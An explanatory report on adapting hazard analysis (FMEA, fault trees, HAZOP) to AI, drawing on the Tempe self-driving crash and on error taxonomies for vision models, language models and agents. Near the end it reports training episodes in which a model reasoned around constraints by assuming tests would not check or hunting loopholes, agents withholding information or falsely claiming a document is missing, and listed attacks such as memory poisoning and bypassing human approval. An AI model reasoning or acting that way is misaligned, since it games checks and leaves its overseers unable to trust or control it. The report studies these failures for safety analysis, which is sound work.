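The official probable cause is a poor place to start. The NTSB gave it as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes. An analyst who copied only the probable cause would write an entry about distracted drivers and miss the software's design. The report's 19 findings and factual chapters contain much more.

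Sometimes one finding needs to become two entries. Uber's late braking involved both a one-second delay and a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly braking could build up. If braking builds up steadily from zero at a rate *j*, the speed lost after *t* seconds is ½*jt*². With *j* = 5 and *t* = 1.2, that is 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. So without the delay, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20.

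An analyst would not have found this hazard in Uber's own accident record. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. But operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had used moving dummies to train its operators for this situation, but had not prepared its software for it. An analyst should therefore read training material and talk to operators as well as collecting accident reports.

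### Finding the right level of detail

A finding usually needs rewording before another team can use it. Wood and Allford give the example of a pipe that broke because it was corroded. "Replace the pipe" helps only the plant that owns it. A closer look showed that inspectors had skipped the pipe because it was hard to reach, and staff had assumed it was as new as its neighbour. The lesson for other plants is to include hard-to-reach equipment in routine tests and not to guess its age when there are no documents.

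The discarded positions at Tempe can be worded in at least three ways.

| Wording | What another designer can do with it |
|---|---|
| **Too specific:** Uber's software discarded the earlier positions of a woman pushing a bicycle when it reclassified her from vehicle to bicycle. | Dismiss it, because the new product does not use Uber's software. |
| **Too general:** The AI failed to recognise a pedestrian. | Agree with it, because every detector sometimes fails, and learn nothing about what to change. |
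| **Useful:** The tracker discards an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, so the system does not predict that a moving person will cross its path. | Check the tracker's code, or change the classification during a test and see what happens to the prediction. |

A useful hazard entry is general enough to apply to products other than the one in the accident, but specific enough that it doesn't apply to every product. It names a mechanism and its effect, and leaves out the company, the road and the date.

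The bicycle is harder to turn into an entry. Someone pushing a bicycle has an unusual outline, which may be why the classification kept changing, and people with prams or wheelchairs might cause the same trouble. The NTSB did not establish that the bicycle was the reason, but the analyst can add an entry about people with large objects if it is marked as a guess.

### Entries for a delivery robot

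Suppose a company is designing a delivery robot that tracks people with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It buys the wheeled base from a supplier, and the base has its own sensor that stops the wheels when something is close. One attendant in a control room watches several robots and can stop any of them. The company could draw the following entries from the Tempe report.

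| Finding at Tempe | Entry for the robot | Can it occur in this design? |
|---|---|---|
| The car approached a person whose crossing it had not predicted. | The robot keeps moving towards a person who is about to cross its path. | Yes. This is the hazard. |
| The software discarded earlier positions when the classification changed. | The tracker loses a person's earlier positions when their classification changes. | Yes. The tracker starts again with each new classification. |
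| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no crossing goal. | The software assumes that people walk along the pavement and not across it. | Yes. People also step out of doorways and parked cars. |
| Uber delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms. | The robot delays an emergency stop to avoid stopping unnecessarily. | No. The present design stops at once. |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. | Fitting the navigation software disables the base's own stop. | Not known. Ask the supplier. |
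| The operator was looking at a phone. | The attendant is not watching when a robot needs help. | Yes. The attendant has several robots to watch. |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings of operators. | Nobody checks how quickly attendants respond. | Not known. The company has not written the procedure. |

If analysts decide that a hazard doesn't apply to their system, they should give a reason based on the design and keep the entry on the list in case the design changes. Until autumn 2017, for example, Uber could have reasoned that a second operator would notice a distracted driver. That reason no longer held once the company decided to run more cars with one operator each.

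The analyst also needs to reassess the harm. The robot is unlikely to kill anyone by hitting them, but it could knock over a frail person or push someone off the kerb into traffic. Carrying over the Tempe death unchanged would overstate the danger of the impact itself, and the analyst might miss these other harms.

For each entry, the company should record the report and the date of the version used, the relevant passage, and whether the investigators established the finding or the analyst inferred it. The entry on lost positions would cite the NTSB's account of path prediction and be marked "established". The entry on people with large objects would cite the changing classifications and be marked "inferred".

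The hazard in the first row goes at the top of a fault tree. It occurs when the software fails to predict the crossing, the base's own stop does not act, and the attendant does not intervene. The software fails if it has lost the person's earlier positions and has no crossing path for their current classification. The path may be missing because the classification is wrong or because the software has no crossing path for pedestrians. The base's stop may be disabled or its sensor broken. The attendant may be busy with another robot or may have lost the connection. The tree therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets, each with four events.

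Four failures at once may be more likely than it sounds, because some of them could be permanent. If the robot ships with no crossing path for pedestrians and with the base's stop disabled, only a lost track and a busy attendant are still needed. Uber's car was in much the same position, since its designers had built in several of the gaps and left the operator as the main protection. The tree also includes a broken sensor and a lost connection, neither of which played any part at Tempe. The analyst has to think of branches like these, because the accident report supplies only some of them.

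### Causes that investigators do not look for

An investigator can always ask "why?" once more, so someone has to choose where the investigation stops. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call this choice arbitrary. They argue that the causes an investigation emphasises depend heavily on the investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen, which come partly from their method. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight investigation manuals, similarly concluded that the causes investigators found reflected the accident model in their manual, and that those causes then typically became the problems to fix.

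Investigators' interests can also shape an accident report. Wood and Allford note that a company's own investigators may avoid blaming its leaders, while investigators influenced by a trade union may concentrate on management. A court settlement can also keep details from the public. The problem extends beyond new technology. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), regulators in several countries still want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes.

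The Tempe crash shows how much the causes an analyst finds can depend on the method. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, reanalysed the crash with a method that looks for hidden failures at every level, from front-line staff to regulators, including biases in people's decisions. One such bias is "techno-solutionism", treating a problem as purely technical and ignoring its social setting. Appicharla also argues that a British standard for automated vehicle trials overlooks such biases. These causes differ from the NTSB's, but the findings also depend on the method, because Appicharla set out to find biases. Appicharla acknowledges that such studies depend on what the original investigators could obtain, and that people who know the outcome tend to overestimate what others could have foreseen.

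It is best to keep a report's recorded facts separate from its verdict. An analyst who thinks the NTSB put too much weight on the operator can use its timeline and reach a different conclusion. Wood and Allford encourage analysts to disagree with a report when its own evidence supports them. They also recommend combining methods, such as a timeline, a bow tie and then a technique designed for organisational causes. Combining methods takes longer, and it cannot recover facts that nobody collected, such as how the woman had reached the strip between the two carriageways, which the NTSB could not find out.

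This difficulty is also less serious for a hazard list than for a verdict, which is wrong if it leaves out the main cause. A hazard entry with a missing cause can still be useful, because the analyst looks for more causes when building the fault tree. The greater danger is that the analyst would not think of that kind of cause either, since people trained on the same manual are likely to overlook the same causes.

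### Reports that name no technical cause

For most AI incidents, the analyst has only news reports to work from. Even for the Tempe crash, journalists relied on the investigators for the technical cause. When Fortune (2019) reported that the software's design had not considered jaywalking pedestrians, it was quoting the NTSB, almost 20 months after the crash. Early accounts can also change. KQED's *Safety Agency*, based on the NTSB's first findings, reported that the software determined about 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking. The final report put this at 1.2 seconds. Even small changes like this are a good reason to record which version an entry came from.

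An analyst can sometimes infer possible causes from a very short record. Wood and Allford discuss a three-sentence record of an ammonia leak at a food factory, where someone cut a pipe wrongly during demolition and released 700 kg of gas. The record gives no reason for the mistake. They suggest that either nobody had checked that the equipment was empty and sealed off, or nobody had consulted a diagram of the connecting pipes. Another factory can guard against both without knowing which one is right.

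They set strict conditions for this kind of reasoning. The analyst should know similar accidents, consider every reasonable explanation, accept one only if it is far more plausible than the others, and even then describe it only as potential. The text must also contain some hint of that explanation. The conditions can be a little looser for a hazard list, because it covers what could happen rather than what did. If three explanations are equally plausible, the analyst can list all three, and a wrong one only wastes the time spent checking it. But the analyst should not treat any of them as evidence of how often that cause occurs.

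Pittaras and McGregor built this distinction into their labels for the AI Incident Database. They label each incident with the system's goal, the methods and technologies it uses, and the technical causes of its failure. One such cause is "concept drift", where the data a model receives in use gradually changes from the data it was trained on. A reader can nearly always tell the goal from a report and can often make a good guess at the method, but reports rarely include the cause.

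The annotator works from the system's goal to the cause of the failure. For a translation error, the annotator first labels the goal as translation and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses those incidents and expert knowledge of translation software to infer which method the system probably used, then searches by method and uses the results to suggest likely causes of failure. The annotator links every label to a passage in the reports, explains it in writing, and marks it "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than average.

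Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents this way by November 2022, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. On average, each incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes of failure. Of all these labels, 48.68 per cent were known and the rest were potential. The averages imply about 304 labels, including 49 goals, and about 148 of the 304 were known. If all the goals were known, only 99 of the 255 labels for methods and causes were, or about 39 per cent. So most of those 255 labels were probably informed guesses, even though experts had assigned them.

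The guesses may also reinforce one another. If annotators mark one translation failure as a potential case of biased training data, the next annotator will see that label when looking up similar incidents and may be more inclined to choose it. A cause could then look common mainly because people kept suggesting it. The "potential" mark and the linked passages make it possible to check for this, but only if the analyst copies them into the hazard list along with the cause.

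The labels for causes also cover only technical failures, although Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. For the Tempe accident, the labels could cover the changing classifications and the discarded positions, but not the phone, the missing second operator or the recordings that supervisors rarely watched. An analyst who relied on the labels alone would leave out the last two rows of the robot's table.

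## Which error classifications exist for vision models, and how do they supply causes?

Accident reports rarely explain why a model failed, so an analyst usually has to look elsewhere for technical causes. Vision models, which find and identify things in images, have the oldest and most detailed error classifications. Before using one, the analyst needs to know whether it lists wrong outputs, conditions that trigger errors, or faults developers introduced in the data or training.

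Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a low sun and its detector misses a man pushing a pram. The wrong output is the missed person, the trigger is the glare, and the underlying fault might be that the developers collected few training images with a low sun. These three belong in different places in an FMEA table.

| What the list contains | Example for the robot | Where it fits in the FMEA table |
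|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | The detector misses a person. | Failure mode |
| Conditions that trigger errors | A low sun dazzles the camera. | Possible causes, and sometimes means of detection |
| Faults in data or training | Few training images show a low sun. | Possible causes, and often recommended action |

Glare is a possible cause of the failure mode "missed person", so an analyst who enters both as failure modes will analyse one problem twice. But without a cause such as glare, the entry "missed person" leaves the analyst nothing to test or fix. None of the three lists can be used to fill in the effects column, because effects depend on the machine.

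### Types of wrong output

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a class, such as "person", and a confidence score. Testers compare these boxes with ones people drew by hand. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts the differences into six types. Its software needs only the detector's output and the hand-drawn boxes, so it works with detectors of any design.

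The sorting depends on how far two boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Bolya and colleagues normally treat a box as well placed if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5. They treat a box as background if its IoU with every real object is 0.1 or less.

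For example, a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000. The detector draws a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.33 and the detector's box counts as badly placed. If it were only 10 pixels off, the IoU would be 0.6 and it would count as correct. If it were 35 pixels off, the IoU would be 0.07, so the box would count as a false alarm on the background and the person would count as missed.

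| Type of error | Overlap with a real object | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | At least 0.5, but the wrong class | A well-placed box labels a person as a bicycle. |
| Localisation | Between 0.1 and 0.5, right class | A box labelled "person" covers only the legs. |
| Classification and localisation | Between 0.1 and 0.5, wrong class | A box covers only the legs and labels them as a dog. |
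| Duplicate | At least 0.5, right class, but a more confident box has already matched the object | Two boxes mark the same person. |
| Background | 0.1 or less with every object | A box marks a shadow as a person. |
| Missed object | No match, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it | A person beside a parked car has no box. |

Bolya and colleagues built on what they call the foundational work on summarising detection errors, a method that Hoiem and colleagues published in 2012. That method explained false alarms and left missed objects to a separate analysis. It also counted a box in the wrong place with the wrong class as a classification error, and someone had to decide by hand which classes were similar enough to confuse.

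A classification made for one kind of object can be more specific. A list for pedestrians could separate small figures, partly hidden figures, cyclists and people seen from the side. If most of the people in the training images were walking parallel to the car, the detector would learn mainly from front and back views. It might then miss people seen from the side, such as someone crossing in front of the car.

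TIDE cannot find such a pattern by itself. According to *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of diagnostic tools, it is designed to use only the information about the images that developers already had for training. It can break errors down by an object's size, which can be calculated from its bounding box, but not by glare or prams unless someone has labelled them. Testers can fill part of this gap with a second tool. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends using TIDE alongside Diagnosis, which compares results for objects of different sizes and shapes, from the smallest tenth of each class to the largest.

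### What each type of error costs

Bolya and colleagues also measured how much each type of error lowers a detector's average precision, the usual score. To calculate it, testers rank the detector's boxes by confidence and work down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Testers plot precision against recall, then smooth the curve by giving each level of recall the best precision that the detector reaches there or further down the list. Average precision is the area under the smoothed curve.

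To find the cost of one type of error, the software corrects only that type and calculates the score again:

ΔAP = score after the correction − original score

Suppose a test contains four people, and the detector produces four boxes, ranked by confidence. The first and third boxes each correctly mark a different person, the second marks a shadow, and the fourth covers only the legs of another person. The remaining person has no box. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person and 2/3 when it finds the second. The detector gets no credit for the other two people.

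| Correction | Calculation | Score out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 | 41.7 | |
| Move the badly placed box | (1 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 0) ÷ 4 | 62.5 | 20.8 |
| Remove the box on the shadow | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Leave the missed person out of the count | (1 + 2/3 + 0) ÷ 3 | 55.6 | 13.9 |

The gains add up to about 43 of the 58.3 points that separate the detector from a perfect score, because correcting several types together gains more than the sum of correcting each alone. Some earlier tools corrected the types one after another and kept each correction in place. With that method, removing the shadow box last in this example would gain 16.7 points instead of 8.3. Bolya and colleagues found that the method had made background errors look more important than they were.

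These score losses are useful for improving a detector, but they do not measure danger. The badly placed box in the example lowers the score more than the missed person does, even though it still gives the robot a sign that somebody is there. An analyst should therefore not copy the losses into the severity column of an FMEA. Bolya and colleagues similarly note that a slightly misplaced box matters little in finding a tumour, which a doctor can locate more exactly, but can make a robot's gripper miss.

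The analyst should also check which boxes the robot acts on. TIDE counts boxes at every confidence level, but a robot may ignore those below a certain score. If the detector marks a child with a confidence of 0.2 and the robot ignores everything below 0.5, TIDE counts the child as found and the robot drives on. Rerunning the analysis with only the boxes the robot uses would reveal the miss.

The ranking of error types also depends on how much overlap testers require between a predicted box and the true one. Bolya and colleagues tested a detector called Mask R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, missed objects lowered the detector's score by 7.0 points and badly placed boxes lowered it by 6.2. When the same detector was scored at a threshold of 0.7, missed objects still lowered its score by 7.0 points, but badly placed boxes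 lowered it by 18.1.

Some recorded errors come from bad labels rather than from the detector. Bolya and colleagues traced 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors to bad labels, such as objects that nobody had marked. Bad labels also explained 30 of 100 localisation errors. Other cases had no clear answer, such as whether a mannequin should count as a person. The detectors they tested are at least six years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current detectors. The six error types are still usable because they depend only on boxes and classes.

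### Conditions that make vision difficult

HAZOP guidewords need a defined intention, and a learned model has no full specification to provide one. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) avoids much of this difficulty by applying the guidewords to the whole path that information takes to a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches an observer, the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm to interpret. Engineers can describe what they expect at most of these points even if they cannot specify the algorithm.

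The researchers divided the path into seven parts, treating the camera's optics and electronics separately and adding a part for interactions between objects. They described each part with parameters. The medium's parameters were its transparency, colour, texture, particles and effects on light waves. They then combined every parameter with the seven standard guidewords and ten new ones about space and time, such as CLOSE, IN FRONT OF and FASTER.

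| Part of the path | Parameter and guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity, MORE | The light is stronger than expected. | Lit objects look washed out. |
| Medium | Particles, FASTER | Particles move faster than expected. | Blurred particles hide the scene. |
| Several objects | Reflectance, CLOSE | A reflecting object is closer than expected. | The program takes a mirrored scene for a real one. |
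| Observer | Exposure, LESS | The exposure is shorter than expected. | Dark areas lose detail. |
| Algorithm | Models, PART OF | The program's models are incomplete. | The program makes wrong detections. |

Zendel and colleagues call these entries "visual hazards", meaning anything that makes a vision program lose information. In the sense of "hazard" used for the delivery robot, glare is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. An analyst who copies the entries should therefore relabel them as possible causes.

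Nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. They worked separately through the 884 combinations of the 52 parameters and 17 guidewords, then compared their answers. Some combinations had several meanings and some had none, and the experts ended up with 947 meaningful entries. The full published checklist has 1,470 entries, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023). That total may include combinations for which the experts found no meaning, since a 2017 version with 947 meaningful entries already used entry numbers as high as 1,350.

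Reusing the checklist saves most of that year, but the analyst still has to adapt it. Six experts did this for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance by matching points between two cameras' images. Of the 947 entries, they judged 552 irrelevant and 289 relevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test images alone. They searched three popular sets of test images for the 289 relevant conditions. The set with the most, a collection of street scenes called KITTI, contained only 76. Conditions involving several light sources, the medium or the camera's sensor were often missing from all three sets. A program could therefore do well on these tests while its developer still doesn't know how it handles most of the listed conditions.

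The researchers also checked whether the listed conditions caused errors. They marked image areas that showed a condition, such as a wall without texture, and ran six stereo programs. The programs' error rates in these areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for whole images. Randomly placed areas of the same size gave results similar to whole images, so the size of the marked areas did not explain the difference. This is good evidence that the experts could recognise difficult scenes. It is weaker evidence about learned models, because engineers had designed all six programs by hand and the experts had marked only a few examples of each condition.

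Zendel later used the checklist to plan WildDash, a set of road images from around the world. Testers can calculate how much each condition lowers a program's score. The set also includes images outside the program's intended use, for which the program should report that it cannot interpret the scene. An ordinary test rewards a lucky guess on such an image, even though guessing is unsafe in a vehicle.

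A checklist for vision also stops at the program's output, so a robot needs further entries for what it does next. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) takes guidewords from SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, and extends them to physical actions. For example, the guideword VALUE, which originally meant that data had the wrong value, now also covers wrong movements and excessive force. Longer lists create more combinations, however, and *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that their number can grow out of control. It also warns that the results depend greatly on the analysts' ability and teamwork.

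### From a checklist to tests

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used CV-HAZOP to choose tests for image classifiers, which assign a whole image to a class. They planned to alter single images, so they dropped entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and changes over time. That left 954 of the 1,470 entries.

They then collected 50 image alterations from two existing software packages and found that 45 matched an entry. They removed 14 whose strength they could not vary smoothly. Several of the remaining 31 matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry. They tested the final eight, which included blur, frost, brightness and added noise.

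The tests needed a limit on how strongly images could be altered, since no model can recognise a car in a completely white picture. Hu and colleagues based the limit on human eyesight. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers found how strongly they could alter the images before people's accuracy clearly fell. Up to that strength, they required a classifier to be as accurate as on the original images. Using a similar limit, they also required it to keep giving the same answers.

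None of the 13 classifiers the researchers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but the shortfalls were often small. The six classifiers trained on ordinary photographs each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under every alteration in the comparison. With added noise, for example, the widely used classifier ResNet50 fell from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. The researchers passed a classifier only if they could confidently rule out any loss, so one that lost nothing in the sample could still fail. The seven classifiers for very small, blurry images did worse, and one fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

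The method is more useful to an analyst than the scores, because telling cars from other things is much easier than finding every pedestrian in a street, and all 13 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. With the method, an analyst can test a possible cause such as "frost on the lens" against a pass mark, and can repeat the test on whichever model the robot will use.

Tests on single images also miss problems that develop over time. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its classification of the woman and discarding her earlier positions. An analyst could not find that fault by altering one image or counting TIDE's error types in each image. The entries that Hu and colleagues dropped are a good place to look for video tests.

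### Faults in data and training

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) catalogued the mistakes developers make when building neural networks, which most modern vision systems use. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted 375 faults into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, its training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to programming libraries.

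The interviews produced a very different picture from the written records.

| Fault | Cases in written records | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays of data with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Missing preparation of the training data | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong preparation of the training data | 2 | 15 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |

This is probably because developers use forums for problems that a stranger can solve. Someone on a forum can correct a line of code but can't supply 10,000 more photographs. An analyst who relied only on public bug reports would therefore see many cases of data with the wrong shape and almost none of wrong labels. This matters for safety because data of the wrong shape often stops the program, so the developer notices, while a model trained on wrong labels runs normally and gives wrong answers.

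Some coding mistakes are silent too. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran anyway. Humbatova and colleagues later surveyed another 21 developers about 15 groups of faults. For 13 of the groups, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault, and about a quarter had encountered even the least common kind. The survey did not measure how often these faults reach a finished product.

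Researchers still use the taxonomy as a reference list. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compares the code of faulty models before and after repair and labels each difference with a fault type from the taxonomy. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) also uses the taxonomy to sort known faults. One of its examples, a model trained on images of handwritten digits, had four faults, all in settings that control how a network calculates or learns. An analyst who finds one plausible fault should therefore keep looking for others.

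Developers can also look for data faults before they collect any data. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes this for aircraft, where certification normally involves tracing software back to detailed written requirements. A learned model gets much of its behaviour from data instead, so the paper suggests an FMEA of the data set. For each source and feature of the data, the analyst asks how it could be wrong or absent and how that would affect the model. The paper uses entries from CV-HAZOP as its example.

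For the delivery robot, one row might list "no images with a low sun" as the failure mode, missing people against the light as the effect, and taking photographs soon after sunrise as the action. In the detector's table, the missing images become a possible cause. If the team cannot collect them, Carter and colleagues suggest generating artificial ones or adding a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and telling the certifying authority about any remaining gap. They offered the method for discussion and reported no trial of it, so it is not known whether it finds more gaps than an ordinary review of the data.

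### Linking a wrong output to its cause

The lists supply candidates for the causes column, but they rarely show which cause produces which output. Kästner's advice to treat a wrong prediction as a basic event is sensible when an analyst has only one mistake to examine. When there are many mistakes, a developer can change one thing and see which type of error becomes rarer.

*Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) describes a detector trained on overhead images with missing labels and badly placed boxes. When the researchers added a step that found missing labels, the detector missed far fewer objects. When they corrected the boxes instead, it made far fewer localisation errors. It also missed fewer objects, which surprised the researchers. A fault in the data can therefore contribute to more than one failure mode, and the analyst may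 need to enter it in several rows.

The name of an error can also lead a developer to work on the wrong part of the detector. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) looks inside detectors and finds that most of the errors TIDE labels as localisation come from the part that classifies objects, not the part that places boxes. In an FMEA, "badly placed box" still describes the failure mode well, but the cause needs its own evidence.

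Conditions are easier to investigate, because a tester can photograph the same scene in different light. The robot can sometimes also recognise them during use. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests checking for very dark, low-contrast or blurry images, then switching to a backup or reducing what the system does. For example, the robot could slow down when the sun dazzles its camera, even if it cannot tell whether it has missed anyone. The analyst can enter this check under means of detection.

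Faults in the data matter especially when a design relies on two detectors. Kästner notes that different models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the robot's designers add a second detector from another supplier, but both suppliers trained their detectors on the same public images, in which nobody had labelled people with prams. The fault tree should then show the missing labels as one basic event that can disable both detectors, instead of two separate failures that must occur together.

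## Which error classifications exist for language models and AI agents?

Published lists of language-model errors go out of date faster than those for object detectors. A detector outputs boxes and class names, so the six error types that Bolya and colleagues defined in 2020 still fit new detectors. A language model can output any text, and there is rarely one correct answer to compare it with. The text can be false, unfaithful to the document it summarises, poorly reasoned or contrary to an instruction, and it can have one of these faults without the others. Lists for AI agents are even harder to keep current, because an agent's errors include actions. Each new tool that developers connect to a model, such as a payment service, creates new ways for it to do damage.

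### Errors in text

Pan, Hong and Xie (September 2026) adapted FMEA to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Their table lists 12 failure modes, two of which are errors in what a model writes. Unsupported generation, better known as hallucination, is text with no basis in the model's sources. Unsound reasoning includes unjustified leaps, invented premises and omitted constraints, and Pan and colleagues count it as a failure even if the final answer is correct. If a system detects that it has too little evidence and passes the question to a person, they count that as a success.

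An analyst will usually need to divide these two modes further, because different mistakes need different checks.

| Error | Example | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A report quotes a court ruling that does not contain the quotation. | Look up every reference. |
| Unfaithful summary | A summary of a repair manual leaves out a warning. | Compare the summary with the manual. |
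| Faithful use of a bad source | An assistant presents a withdrawn repair procedure as current. | Check the status of the source. |
| Faulty inference | A model quotes two rules correctly and draws a conclusion that follows from neither. | Check each step of the argument. |

An error of the first kind has already embarrassed Deloitte Australia, whose report for the government cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated court quotation. The withdrawn-procedure example is adapted from Pan and colleagues, who point out that no single component may appear to have failed. In that example, comparing the assistant's answer with its source would reveal no error.

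Faulty inference is hard to count because someone has to read the reasoning. Anthropic used a language model to search the training records of its Claude Mythos 5 model for episodes in which Mythos 5 acknowledged a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. The search flagged 3.4 per cent of episodes early in training and 2.0 per cent late, according to figures Anthropic published in September 2026.

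| Form of biased reasoning | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| The tests will not check for this violation | 42.1% |
| An excuse to give up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key contains | 15.5% |
| Finding a loophole | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
| The setting is not real | 0.5% |
| Two other forms | 0.2% |

These figures do not measure how often the model reasons badly in ordinary use, because training tasks are artificial and many have flaws that encourage shortcuts. Anthropic also advises caution about absolute rates from a single automated classifier. The forms are still useful as failure modes and are more specific than "unsound reasoning".

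### How researchers built MAST

The best-known classification of agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and Pan (2025). It covers systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task. For example, one agent may write code while another tests it. The October 2025 version draws on 1,642 traces (complete records of a run) from seven software frameworks.

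The researchers developed the categories from 150 of these traces using grounded theory, a social science method. Coders start without fixed categories, label the problems they see, and merge or split the labels as they read more. This produced 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent disobeys the task specification or keeps repeating a step. |
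| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent withholds information or acts against its own stated reasoning. |
| Checking and finishing | About 24% | The agents stop too early or do not verify the result. |

Each percentage is a share of the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail, so an analyst cannot copy it into a likelihood column. The percentages come from models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

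To test whether the definitions were clear, coders independently labelled 15 traces and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 90 per cent of labels and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.8. The MAST coders reached 0.88. An AI annotator built to label traces in bulk reached 0.77 against human labels. Both figures are high, but 15 traces is a small sample.

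Other studies of agent failures, with different categories and tasks, suggest that such agreement is hard to achieve. *BenchTrace* (2026) had two AI models label failures in six kinds of task. Even when both marked roughly the same steps as a central failure, their agreement on the type of failure ranged from a κ of 0.23 to 0.64. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people tried to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Before discussion, their agreement on a similar measure was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The AI annotator in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled 96 runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38.

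Annotators can also overlook failures. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 MAST traces, added 780 others, and used an AI judge to look for "implicit failures". When two people checked 45 of the traces, they found another 21 failures in 11 of them, but only five of the 21 were found by both. An analyst who takes a failure mode from a labelled trace should therefore read the trace as well as the label.

### Agents that work for different people

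MAST is built on the assumption that all the agents are on the same side, which fails when a shopper's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, since each holds private information and may gain by misleading the other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs of systems whose agents represent different parties, using models from 2026. It argues that classifications built on cooperative agents, such as MAST, overlook misrepresentation, leaks of private information and the difficulty of tracing a failure to one side.

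One of the 20 is a confident claim that something is missing. In a legal task, the lead agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but another agent, which it never contacted, had the document. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. A hazard analyst should therefore not count a second agent as an independent check unless the designers make it consult the source.

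The researchers designed the 488 scenarios to expose failures, and in some they told an agent to conceal the truth. The results therefore show what can go wrong between such agents, but not how often it will.

Some failures are hard to classify even when the agents share a goal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures of forecasting teams to entries in MAST. Two matched, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, only loosely matched the closest entry.

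### Microsoft's list and the reliability table

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, released in April 2025, is based on imagined failures as well as observed ones. The company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, carried out an FMEA of current agents and of agents it expected in future. An analyst who begins an FMEA with this list is therefore reusing the output of an earlier FMEA.

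The list separates failures that are new with agents, such as an attacker impersonating one agent to another, from older ones that agents make worse. The second group includes poisoned memory and ways to bypass human approval. This approach can identify a failure before it hurts anyone, but it can also include failures that never happen.

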